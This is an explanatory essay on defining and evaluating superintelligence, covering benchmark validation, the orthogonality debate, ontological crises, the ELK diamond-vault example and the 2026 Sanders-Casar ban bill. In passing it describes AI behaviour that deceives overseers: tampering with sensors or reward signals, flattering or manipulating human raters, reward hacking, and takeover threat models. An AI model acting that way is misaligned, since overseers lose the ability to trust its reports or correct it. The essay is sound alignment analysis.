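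The validator accepted the best model's answers to 15% of the questions. Across all models, 144 questions had at least one accepted answer. People were able to check 91 of these questions and found correct answers to 10. The models often cited works that do not exist, which the validator had missed. Models have improved enormously since August 2025, so the low success rate is out of date, but grading the answers is still difficult. On a test with known answers, only 40% of the answers that the most precise validator accepted were correct. Model rankings also changed unpredictably from one validator to another, and Nie and colleagues warn against using validators alone to rank models.

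A question left unanswered on a website is not necessarily hard for experts, since it may never have reached anyone who knew the answer. If a system answers it correctly, that is useful to the person who asked, but it shows only that the system did better than the website's visitors, not that it did better than the best human experts.

Old tests can also provide more information than their scores. Once every good model gets full marks, the scores no longer distinguish between those models, but the models may still solve the problems differently. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) used only correct solutions to easy problems. An AI judge compared the work of two models at a time and decided which model seemed more capable. The researchers used earlier models of known ability for calibration, then predicted how well newer ones would do on harder problems. The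 average squared error was 0.26, about a fifth of the 1.37 they got by assuming that every new model was as good as the average earlier one.

The method worked about equally well whether a new model was slightly or much more capable than the earlier ones. But it failed badly in early 2025, when developers introduced models that reason at length before answering. In mathematics, judges calibrated on older models greatly underestimated the new ones, and hiding the reasoning from the judges reduced the error by only about half. A method that learns what good work looks like from past models may fail on a new kind of model, and the first superintelligence might well be one. The calibration also involved only AI systems, so the predictions do not cover people.

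### Domains without witnesses

Marro and colleagues limit their method to domains where wrong answers contain errors that someone can point to, and leave open whether it would work for policy analysis, ethics or creative writing. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence covers "virtually all domains of interest", which presumably include at least some of these.

Suppose two systems each propose a reform of a country's pensions, with effects over 40 years. Critics can show that some bad plans are bad by finding wrong sums, misquoted statistics and contradictions. But two plans without such mistakes could still lead to very different results. The country can adopt only one, and after 40 years people will know roughly how it turned out but not what would have happened under the other.

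A record of past predictions would help testers judge such a system. If it makes 100 separate yes-or-no forecasts and gets 60 right, its score is two standard errors above the average from coin-tossing, which is fair evidence of skill. If the forecasts are for 20 years ahead, however, the system will be long out of date before anyone can score them. Testers could use forecasts for next month instead, but they would have to assume that a system that is good at those is also good at long-range ones.

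*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that when open-ended work has neither a single right answer nor a rule for checking it, evaluation falls back on human preferences or on models trained to imitate them. This is a reasonable way to judge jokes, which are meant to amuse people, but a poor way to judge pension plans, because a plan can persuade people without being good. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* warns that superhuman models could exploit human judges, and cites flattery as a known example. Preference ratings might therefore rise because a system had become better at pleasing people.

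Once people agree on what a pension system should achieve, comparing two plans is only a problem of measurement. One plan would achieve more than the other, even if nobody ever found out which. Taste may be different, because it is hard to see what would make a machine's poems far better than any human's if no reader enjoyed them or learned to.

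## Setting goals for a system whose concepts exceed ours

Bostrom's "virtually all domains of interest" presumably include ethics, so a superintelligence would be far better than people at working out which goals are worth pursuing. Yet Bostrom also thinks that a superintelligence could devote itself to making as many paperclips as possible. Some philosophers say these claims use "intelligence" in two different senses. Giving such a system a better goal is also difficult because people have to state the goal in human concepts, which the system's model of the world may not contain.

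### Whether intelligence includes judging goals

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. By "intelligence" he meant roughly skill at finding means to ends. Stuart Armstrong, who defended a version of the thesis in *General purpose intelligence*, thought "efficiency" would be a better word.

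*Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) examines the standard argument that AI could wipe out humanity. Its two premises are that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goals (the orthogonality thesis). Müller and Cannon think each premise is true on some reading. But they think the claim about losing control needs "general" intelligence, which is like ours but greater, while the claim about goals holds only for "instrumental" intelligence, which serves whatever goal it is given. If "intelligence" means different things in the two premises, the conclusion does not follow.

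Müller and Cannon imagine a Go program, "AlphaGo+++", that is superhumanly good at finding ways to win. People who accept the standard argument expect it to realise that it cannot win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent, but not that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this distinction arbitrary. If the program can think about banks and off switches, they see no reason why it would never ask whether winning is worthwhile.

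They also compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to follow orders, with a general, who keeps reconsidering what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. But the general reconsiders her means very broadly without reconsidering her final goal of winning the war, which is what Bostrom expects of a superintelligence.

The mathematician Olle Häggström replies that all intelligence is instrumental. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021), he accepts that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goal. But it would need a standard for deciding whether to replace that goal, and the standard it has is the goal itself. A paperclip maximiser that considered protecting ecosystems instead would compare how many paperclips each goal would lead to, and would nearly always keep its current one.

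There are exceptions. Häggström imagines a more powerful AI that threatens to destroy the maximiser and every paperclip it finds unless the maximiser adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal. If the maximiser agrees, the other AI will keep a heap of $10^{17}$ paperclips. Agreeing would lead to more paperclips than refusing, so the maximiser changes its goal. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) suggest that an AI might also rewrite its goals to become better at bargaining or at resisting blackmail.

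The philosopher Leonard Dung separates ability from motive more explicitly, arguing in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (Dung) that a superintelligence might give the best available answers to moral questions and still not care about them. People often revise their goals on reflection, which is evidence for Müller and Cannon's view. Dung replies that people do not revise basic drives such as the need to breathe, and that an AI's final goal may be more like those drives.

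A sufficiently intelligent AI would be motivated to act morally if there were objective moral truths, if any sufficiently intelligent agent would discover them, and if anyone who knew them were moved to act on them. Häggström calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and admits that it would defeat most of his argument. He also admits that his reasoning is somewhat circular, because he assumed that an AI could have a stable goal such as making paperclips, and the Tall Order implies that it could not.

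Parts of the Tall Order are fairly popular. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths, and 41% accepted or leaned towards moral internalism, the view that a sincere moral judgement necessarily brings some motivation or reason to act. But Dung thinks even a strong form of internalism would offer no protection. A professor could write excellent ethics papers and feel no inclination to behave well. Internalists accept this, but say the professor is not making genuine moral judgements. By the same reasoning, an AI that wrote even better papers and then turned everyone into paperclips would not be making genuine moral judgements, but it would be just as dangerous.

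An AI that acted on moral truth would not necessarily spare humanity either. Häggström recalls Bostrom discussing the possibility that morality truly requires maximising pleasure. An AI might then convert all available matter, including people, into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which humanity would keep the Milky Way and the AI would convert the other galaxies.

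Existing AI gives some support to the orthogonality thesis. Dung points out that developers can use reinforcement learning to train a system to excel at collecting almost any reward they choose, including a mistaken one. Some video-game programs, for instance, have learned to move in circles collecting points instead of playing the game as intended. He leaves open whether developers could train the much broader abilities of a superintelligence with an equally wide choice of rewards. The thesis concerns only what is possible, and *A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses* criticizes its defenders for moving from the possibility of an intelligent AI with hostile goals to the likelihood of one.

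Müller and Cannon have found a real ambiguity, but it weakens careless uses of Bostrom's definition more than the definition itself. The definition compares performance, so a superintelligence would have to be excellent at moral reasoning, just as at chemistry. Whether it would act on its moral conclusions is a separate question about its motives. The meaning of "excellent at moral reasoning" is less clear if there are no moral truths. It could still mean reasoning that is consistent and well informed, but two systems could meet that standard and reach opposite conclusions.

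### A goal stated in terms of something that does not exist

Until well into the 19th century, many scientists thought that heat was an invisible fluid called caloric, which flowed from hot things to cold ones. Suppose engineers of the time had built an intelligent machine and told it to store as much caloric as possible. If the machine then studied physics and learned that heat is the motion of molecules, its goal would be about a fluid it no longer believed in.

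Suppose it can either melt a kilogram of ice at 0 °C or warm a kilogram of water from 0 to 20 °C. Melting takes about four times as much heat, so under the old theory the machine would choose to melt the ice. Under the new one, its choice depends on what it decides to count:

| What the machine counts instead of caloric | Melting the ice | Warming the water | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because there is no fluid | 0 | 0 | either |
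| Energy absorbed | 334 kJ | 84 kJ | melt |
| Molecular motion, as shown by a rise in temperature | 0 °C | 20 °C | warm |

Energy and motion give different answers because most of the energy that melts ice loosens the bonds between molecules rather than speeding the molecules up. The discovery that heat is molecular motion therefore suggests replacing caloric with motion, but the old theory's rankings fit energy.

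Suppose the machine settles on energy. It was supposed to gather caloric from a fixed supply, but it now knows that friction can produce heat for as long as something keeps doing the work. It could try to turn every source of power on Earth into heat. The engineers would probably be horrified, because they only wanted to warm some houses in winter. They left that purpose out of the goal because under the old theory they had no reason to expect it to matter.

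De Blanc (2011) calls this kind of event an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. An ontology here is an agent's model of the world, including the things it takes to exist. His example is an agent that must maintain a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms, and then adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not clearly defined objects.

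A programmer could avoid the crisis by stating the goal in terms of what the agent perceives. Hutter's AIXI, for instance, maximises a reward signal, and the heat machine could aim for a high reading on a dial. De Blanc rejects this solution because people care about what happens in the world, not about the signal. An agent whose only goal was a high reading might find it easiest to tamper with the dial.

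### Translating a goal into a new model

De Blanc's alternative is to translate each state of the new model into the old one and ask how good the result would have been. Let $U_0(x)$ be the value the agent originally gave to state $x$ of the old model. The translation $\phi(x \mid y)$ is the probability that state $y$ of the new model corresponds to $x$. The new state then has the value

$$U_1(y) = \sum_x \phi(x \mid y)\,U_0(x).$$

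The hard part is choosing the translation. De Blanc wants one that makes the two models agree as closely as possible about what happens. For each action $a$, let $T_0^a$ be the old model's predictions about the next state and $T_1^a$ the new model's. A second map, $\psi$, translates from the old model to the new one. The agent should be able to translate a new state into the old model, predict the effect of an action there, and translate the result back, and get roughly what the new model predicts directly:

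$$\psi\,T_0^a\,\phi \approx T_1^a.$$

The same should hold in the opposite direction, and the models should also agree about what the agent will see. A program adjusts $\phi$ and $\psi$ little by little to reduce the total disagreement.

De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five positions. In the best of ten runs, the program matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, the new second position with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It split the new middle position about equally between the old second and third. Only the right-hand end kept a value of 1, so the agent still went there, as most people would expect.

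A goal with intermediate values can be translated in more than one way, and the choice can change what the agent does. If the four original positions were worth 0, 1, 2 and 3, de Blanc's translation gives the five new positions values of about 0, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3, whereas spacing them evenly gives 0, 0.75, 1.5, 2.25 and 3. Suppose the agent can either take the second position for certain or accept a gamble with a 30% chance of the right-hand end and a 70% chance of the left. The gamble is worth 0.9 under both sets of values. The agent would refuse it with de Blanc's values and accept it with the evenly spaced ones, and nothing in the original goal determines which values are right.

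The translation can fail altogether if the goal concerns something that never affects what the agent sees or can do. Suppose the agent wants a distant stranger to be happy, and both models include a stranger who may be happy or unhappy with no visible consequences. De Blanc's method uses only the structure of the models and ignores the labels on their states. "Happy" in one model would therefore match "unhappy" in the other as well as it matches "happy", and the wrong match would reverse the goal.

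For caloric, the method would probably favour energy over temperature. Caloric theory correctly predicted the result of mixing hot and cold water, and energy, like caloric, stays constant in mixing. But no translation makes the theory right about friction, so the outcome would depend on how often the machine's actions involved friction. De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc. It covers only models with a finite number of states, and would take too much computation for large ones.

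### What human values refer to

The agent in de Blanc's corridor translates its own goal, but a superintelligence meant to serve people would have to translate their goals from their model of the world, which it could not inspect directly. The alignment researcher John Wentworth calls this the pointers problem, because a concept such as "tree" or "happiness" seems to point at something in the world, and the AI has to find out what that is.

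In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth observes that people care about things they infer rather than perceive, such as other people's feelings, and that they want those things to be real. A parent wants a child to be happy, not just to look happy. Wentworth calls the inferred things latent variables. Some of them may not exist. If someone sincerely wants the ghosts of their ancestors to be content, it isn't obvious what an AI that knows there are no ghosts should do for them.

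He shows that the problem arises even for a perfectly rational person, who always picks the action with the highest expected value. An AI that tried to help could use the person's model of the world, which may be wrong, or its own, in which the things the person values may not appear. It also could not learn everything from the person's choices. Suppose the value of an outcome is $f + g$, where $f$ depends on things the person can affect and $g$ on the happiness of strangers they will never affect. When they compare actions $a$ and $b$, the difference in expected value is

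$$E[f + g \mid a] - E[f + g \mid b] = E[f \mid a] - E[f \mid b],$$

because $g$ is the same either way. The person would make the same choices whether they cared deeply about those strangers or wished them harm.

Asking people directly has its own risks. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks which they prefer. In one world, a genocide is taking place in a remote country, but few of the pictures show it, so the person usually doesn't notice. When pictures of news broadcasts show mass graves, the person ranks that world low. The AI may conclude that people prefer genocides that stay out of the news.

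Wentworth doesn't think the problem is hopeless. Any good model of the world would probably include trees as a pattern, since examining one tree helps to predict others, so even an alien could find what the word "tree" refers to. It's unclear how many of the things people care about are like trees in this way. Happiness may be, but "dignity" and "fairness" seem harder to recover from patterns in the physical world alone.

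Understanding a goal is different from having it, as Dung argued about morality. A superintelligence would probably know what people meant by "dignity" at least as well as they do. But to give it dignity as a goal, developers need a training signal that depends on dignity itself and not on something that usually goes with it, such as the approval of a person watching.

### Training on approval

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), contains the standard example of how relying on human approval can go wrong. In the example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. It learns to predict what a camera will show after any sequence of actions. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI carries out the actions whose videos they would rate highly.

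This works as long as a good video means that the diamond is safe. But some sequences of actions are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. The video would look just as good, so the raters would reward this plan as highly as one that protected the diamond. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because the AI is searching for plans that people will approve of.

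More cameras would make tampering harder, but Christiano and colleagues don't want safety to depend on people always having enough of them. They would rather ask the AI whether the diamond is still there. An AI that can predict what a camera will show after someone tampers with it must in some sense have information about the tampering, but it is hard to train the AI to report that information. People can reward correct answers only in cases where they know the answer themselves, and two kinds of "reporter" would do equally well in those cases. A direct translator converts the AI's knowledge into human terms. A human simulator predicts what a person watching the video would believe and reports that.

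Mistakes in the training data make this problem worse. If people label 1,000 videos and get three wrong, the simulator's answers will match all 1,000 labels, while the translator's will match only 997. Training would then favour the simulator, which would output that the diamond was safe whenever the video was convincing.

Christiano and colleagues considered several ways to favour the translator and looked for a counterexample to each. For example, trainers could prefer simpler reporters, since simulating a whole person seems complicated. But if the AI's model of the world were large and strange enough, translating it could be even more complicated. The model might predict the future using principles of sociology that don't refer to what any individual wants or believes. ARC later held a contest for new ideas, and *ELK prize results* discusses a proposal to reward reporters whose answers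 are harder to predict, on the assumption that a translator's answers would vary more. A simulator could defeat this strategy by choosing at random among the possibilities a human viewer would consider plausible.

These counterexamples describe possible outcomes rather than typical ones. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that would work in the worst case, so a method that fails their test might still work for every system anyone builds. But the better a system is at finding unusual plans, the less its developers can rely on the worst case being rare.

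*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey from August 2026, describes how developers are reducing their reliance on people's judgements during training. It arranges training methods on a ladder:

| Level | How training works |
|---|---|
| L0 | People judge individual attempts. |
| L1 | Reusable evaluators, based on human standards, judge the attempts. |
| L2 | Rewards no longer depend on human evaluation. They may come from agreement among a model's own answers or from results in an environment. |
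| L3 | The system also generates tasks and environments, without people continuing to design them. |
| L4 | The model, its rewards, its tasks and its environments all develop together. |

L4 is an idealised endpoint. The vault belongs at the bottom of the ladder, or one level up if a program has learned to imitate the raters. Higher levels avoid the bias towards whatever impresses people, but their signals can also be wrong. If a model gives the same wrong answer to a question seven times out of ten, rewarding agreement makes that answer more likely. According to the survey, a model and its evaluator can adapt to each other while performance by any independent standard stagnates or declines.

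The ladder measures how much people still have to contribute during training, not whether a system is capable or has good goals. Even at the upper levels, people supply the original objectives and safety constraints. A system at L4 could therefore train itself and still have a goal like storing caloric, which its designers chose before anyone knew that caloric does not exist.

### Naming a procedure instead of an outcome

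People can give an AI a procedure for finding a good outcome instead of describing the outcome themselves, much as they can describe an ability without having it. Similarly, a person writing a will can appoint an executor and ask them to do what the writer would have wanted, instead of leaving instructions for every situation they can think of.

Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, is the best-known procedure of this kind. Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. A helper who knows this should give him box B, because Fred would ask for it if he knew where the diamond was. Yudkowsky suggested that an AI should do the same for humanity. It would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had matured together, and would act where those wishes agreed.

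This is a good answer to ontological crises. The engineers who asked for caloric would not have to anticipate the molecular theory of heat, because the machine could work out what they would have asked for if they had known about it, presumably warm houses. An AI could treat ghosts the same way, by considering how people who stopped believing in them would want to honour their ancestors. It would be predicting how people themselves would revise their concepts, so it wouldn't need a general rule for translating old concepts into new ones.

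The procedure still has gaps. What people would want might depend on the order in which they learned things. Someone who spent a year with philosophers and then a year with monks could end up with different values from someone who did the reverse, and "if they knew more" doesn't specify which year comes first. Even if each person's wishes were clear, people might disagree, and if the AI acted only on wishes that everyone shared, it might do very little.

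In a related idea, an AI judges its plans by predicting how satisfied people in the future would be with the results. Christiano and colleagues point out that the AI might find it easier to manipulate those people into being satisfied than to do what they wanted. They suggest asking people in one possible future to judge a different one, so that manipulating the people in a future would not improve that future's rating. But the judges might then have different preferences from the people who would live with the result.

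Christiano and colleagues also give a stranger example, without manipulation, in which a slightly different atmosphere would drive people mad so slowly that nobody noticed. An AI that predicted people's conclusions under many possible atmospheres would find that they go mad in most of them, and it might then treat the mad conclusions as the normal result of careful thought. Christiano and colleagues would have the AI favour conditions close to those people are adapted to. That is sensible, but somebody has to decide which changes matter. A much better education is also an unusual condition, and coherent extrapolated volition depends on changes of that kind.

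AI companies already use a modest form of indirect specification. On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, and removed much of the detailed guidance on style. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company argues that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. It says models should serve what people value, and that instructions are usually the clearest signal of this. OpenAI still sets firm boundaries, and its models remain subject to human oversight. Coherent extrapolated volition has no such safeguards once the AI acts on its conclusions, unless people add them.

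Oversight works well when people can recognise a bad judgement afterwards. If a model books the wrong flight because it misread what a customer wanted, the customer will complain. Oversight works less well when a model tells people they would approve of a plan if they understood it. They can't check this by looking at the plan, because they don't understand it well enough to judge it. They have to check whether the model honestly predicted their considered opinion or just found an account they would believe. This is the same as the difference between the direct translator and the human simulator, with a person's considered opinion in place of the diamond.

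Indirect specification therefore removes the need to foresee how concepts will change, but it requires developers to evaluate the procedure instead. That can be an improvement, since a procedure is sometimes easier to check than its result. Developers could ask an AI to predict what a group of people would conclude about a difficult question after a month of study, seal the prediction, and let the group study the question without the AI's help. A hundred such trials would show fairly well how good the AI was at predicting the results of a month's reflection. They would be much weaker evidence of how well it could predict what people would want after a thousand years of reflection, or after acquiring concepts no human has yet had.

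## How laws, governments and companies define superintelligence

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, under which someone who builds a superintelligence could go to prison for up to 20 years. A court applying this law would have to decide whether a particular system counts, so it could not leave "greatly exceeds" vague as philosophers can. The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). Legislators elsewhere face the same problem of wording. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that the Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced in the British parliament an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill drawn up by the campaign group ControlAI.

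### From "all humans" to "most domains"

The Statement on Superintelligence, published by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The statement describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". This is close to Bostrom's definition and to the one in *Superintelligence ban*, a page on Kris Yotam's wiki, which is systems that would surpass human cognitive abilities in nearly all domains. A chess engine falls far short of this because it only plays chess. No public model of late 2026 qualifies either, since even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra do worse than competent employees at some office work.

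*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, uses a stricter definition: "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks". No system could literally meet it, because nothing can be substantially better than a competent adult at noughts and crosses. This hardly matters in practice, because the treaty would limit the computation used in training, so inspectors would not have to decide whether a system was superintelligent.

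The American bill began with a much broader definition. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar from early September, covered systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks". Most researchers would use the term AGI for a system that only matches people across a broad range of tasks. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* reports that OpenAI released its model Astra on the day Sanders announced the bill, and that OpenAI president Greg Brockman said Astra could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. If he was right, the summary's definition covered a product that was already on sale.

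The summary also included any system that someone could "easily" modify to reach that level. Changing the software around a model can make a big difference to its performance, as GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 suggest. A developer would have to consider what other people might get a model to do as well as what it could do on release.

The sponsors had narrowed the definition by the time they introduced the bill on 23 September. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the definition covers a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. A system that only matches people no longer qualifies, but "most" is a far weaker requirement than "virtually all", since 51 domains out of 100 would be enough. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI in a similar way, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most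 economically valuable work", so the same system could meet OpenAI's definition of AGI and be a superintelligence that the bill would ban.

Whether today's best models beat humans in most domains depends on which humans they are compared with. If Mollick is right that Fable 5.2 is almost as good as most experts at most intellectual work done on a computer, it presumably beats a typical adult at most of that work. It does not beat the best expert in most fields. Senator Sanders described superintelligence as a mind "smarter than any human", which would exclude Fable 5.2, but a judge would have to apply the law's wording rather than his description.

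The phrase "domains or tasks" is also ambiguous. Suppose a system beats people at every task in four domains of 100 tasks each, and loses at every task in six domains of 20 tasks each. It wins in 40% of the domains but at 77% of the tasks, so a prosecutor arguing that it is superintelligent would count tasks, while the defence would count domains.

### The precursor traits

The bill also bans systems that are not superintelligent but have a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which means any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. Del Schlangen explains in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) that the bill lists six such traits and bars anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another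 is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists a system's ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions.

Schlangen argues that this would outlaw the leading AI systems already in use. His best evidence comes from the sponsors, who said in a press release that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". He also cites an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because of AI's help with research. People could argue over whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research. But the word "automate" has no such qualifier, so a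 system that automated research slowly would be illegal too.

Schlangen seems to be right about the leading models, and if he is, another part of the bill makes little sense. It would pause work on "advanced" AI (according to Stan, systems trained with at least $10^{25}$ operations) until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written rules. After that, companies could build such systems if they had a charter from the department. There would be few systems left to charter if nearly all of them already had a forbidden trait. Perhaps the sponsors expect companies to remove the traits, since according to their summary, the department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. But it would be very difficult to remove a system's ability to speed up AI research without also removing its ability to write software.

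Schlangen's objection that the bill bans systems for what they could do, rather than for harm they have done, is weaker. Other laws also ban dangerous conduct before it causes harm. Police can arrest a drunk driver who has not hit anyone, and people may not keep enriched uranium at home even if they never build a bomb. He also objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. But developers often cannot tell what a model will be able to do until they have trained it, so a law that punished only intentional violations would miss developers who took an obvious risk of building a superintelligence.

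### "Super Intelligence" as a name for all AI

On 22 September 2026 President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that the US government would start calling artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence". According to Roll Call, he said the word "artificial" "makes it sound fake". Tom's Guide's *Trump wants to rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’* pointed out that the term already meant something else. A week later, an executive order directed federal agencies to use the new name but did not change the legal definition of AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026).

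In this usage, a chess engine is a super intelligence, and so is a spam filter. The table compares it with the other wordings.

| Wording | Which humans | Which tasks | Lead required | Best public models of late 2026 | Chess engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement, October 2025 | all | essentially all cognitive tasks | significant | no | no |
| Bill, early summary | open | a broad range | none | probably | no |
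| Bill as introduced | open | most domains or tasks | any | depends on which humans | no |
| Bill's precursor traits | none | any one of six abilities | none | yes, by the sponsors' account | probably not |
| White House | none | none | none | yes | yes |

The entry for chess engines and precursor traits is uncertain because the phrase "deceive humans" could apply to game-playing programs. A poker program that bluffs deceives people in the ordinary sense of the word, and a chess engine can set a trap. However, a court would probably find that neither ability could lead to superintelligence.

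The new name makes ordinary sentences ambiguous. In November, *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reported that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year. But as the federal government uses the term, it had already existed for decades. The ambiguity should not affect how courts apply the Sanders-Casar bill, because the bill has its own definition. However, a voter who hears that Congress may ban superintelligence could easily misunderstand what the ban would cover.

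Companies have stretched the term in other ways. In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta wanted to build "personal superintelligence", AI that would help each person pursue their own goals. He said whom the system would serve but not how well it would have to perform, so nobody could use his description to decide whether one of Meta's models qualifies.

In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, proposed "humanist superintelligence", meaning very advanced AI that serves people and stays within limits. He preferred systems built for particular kinds of problem, such as a "medical superintelligence" that could diagnose illnesses at expert level. Under Bostrom's definition, a system that excelled only at medicine would not be a superintelligence, just as Stockfish, which excels only at chess, is not one. Microsoft's usage has a practical advantage, since specialised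 systems may be easier to control, but it drops the breadth that made the original idea distinctive.

In an online debate about this dilution, some people who worry about AI taking over proposed the term "overwhelming superintelligence" for AI that could outthink humanity as a whole. They expected everyone else to keep using "superintelligence" for systems that are brilliant at a few things, and thought a clumsier name would be more likely to keep its meaning. Others replied that "superintelligence" already had the right meaning and that its users should not give it up because of marketing. The new term is also problematic because whether an AI can overwhelm people depends on their defences as well as its intelligence. One participant suggested "takeover-capable AI" instead, which names the danger without specifying how intelligent the system is.

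Having more than one definition does not make the original idea ill defined. "Bank" can mean a lender or the side of a river, and each meaning is clear enough. But people have to state which definition they mean, and anyone who reads a law or a forecast without knowing that there is more than one may misunderstand it.

### What a court or regulator would need

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, the 2026 paper that warned about unspecified reference groups and tasks, also examines what a definition needs if others are to apply it. It used several families of definition to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held under definitions based on performance. It did not hold under definitions based on a broad range of human mental abilities, on levels of capability or on how efficiently a system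 learns new skills. Under an economic definition, the claim could not be judged without evidence that AI was replacing workers. The paper's author did all the scoring himself and used sources from 2024 and 2025, so the results may be out of date. The example still shows how people can agree about what a system does and reach opposite conclusions about whether it is AGI.

To avoid this, a law would have to name the reference group. "Human cognitive performance" could become "the median score of a hundred licensed practitioners in each field, working for eight hours with a computer but without AI". The number and the hours would be arbitrary, as a speed limit is, but a developer could find out whether a system exceeded the threshold. The bill specifies none of this. A defendant facing 20 years in prison would certainly challenge it, and American courts can strike down a criminal law that is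 too vague for ordinary people to know what it forbids.

Fixing the set of tasks is harder. If the law listed the tests, developers could train a model to do slightly worse on them, or concentrate its strengths in areas they don't cover. The tests would also go out of date, perhaps within months, as the rapid rise in scores on ARC-AGI-3 suggests. A regulator could revise the list every year and apply each version only to models trained afterwards. Developers would then know the rules in advance, but a company might be barred from building a model just like one a rival had lawfully built a year earlier.

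The third requirement is a judge with no stake in the answer. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* recommends recording who wrote a definition, who gains from each verdict, who certifies the result, whether outsiders can check it and who may change it. A company's definition can be sensible and still make a poor public standard, as would a safety standard written by the firm it regulates.

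Some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology and revenue depended on when OpenAI reached AGI, so one company had reason to hurry the announcement and the other to delay it. In October 2025 they agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. This settles who decides, but the panel members would still need to agree on which humans to compare the AI with, and on which tasks. Otherwise the result would depend on who was on the panel.

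Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, opposed the ban as soon as it was announced. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) called it too broad and "naive about the complexities in benchmarking", and worried that authoritarians could manipulate the rules. He preferred a proposal by the physicist Anthony Aguirre. Under it, companies could freely build narrow tools, and also systems well below the current frontier in software development, hacking and autonomy. Before building anything with more combined intelligence, generality and autonomy, they would have to convince a capable independent authority that they could control it.

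Aguirre's version replaces the human reference group with existing AI models, which testers can run as often as they like under identical conditions. It also requires the developer to prove that a system is safe, so the government doesn't have to prove that it is superintelligent. Someone must still interpret "combined" by deciding how to weigh autonomy against intelligence. A criminal court would need a precise formula for this, but an authority that can refuse permission in doubtful cases does not.

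### Defining it by danger

Most people who want to ban superintelligence are worried about losing control of it, and would not object to a system that was only very good at a subject like chemistry. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Sanders's office, refers throughout to machines humans cannot control. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Casar as saying "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control". Sanders and Casar's bill therefore has a second definition, which covers any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, regardless of its scores on intelligence tests.

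Defining superintelligence by danger avoids the problem of weighting domains. If the only question is whether a system could seize power, nobody has to decide how much poetry counts relative to engineering. The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Trahan's office takes a similar approach to AI in general. The terms it defines include "catastrophic risk", "critical safety incident" and "independent verification organization", a kind of outside inspector.

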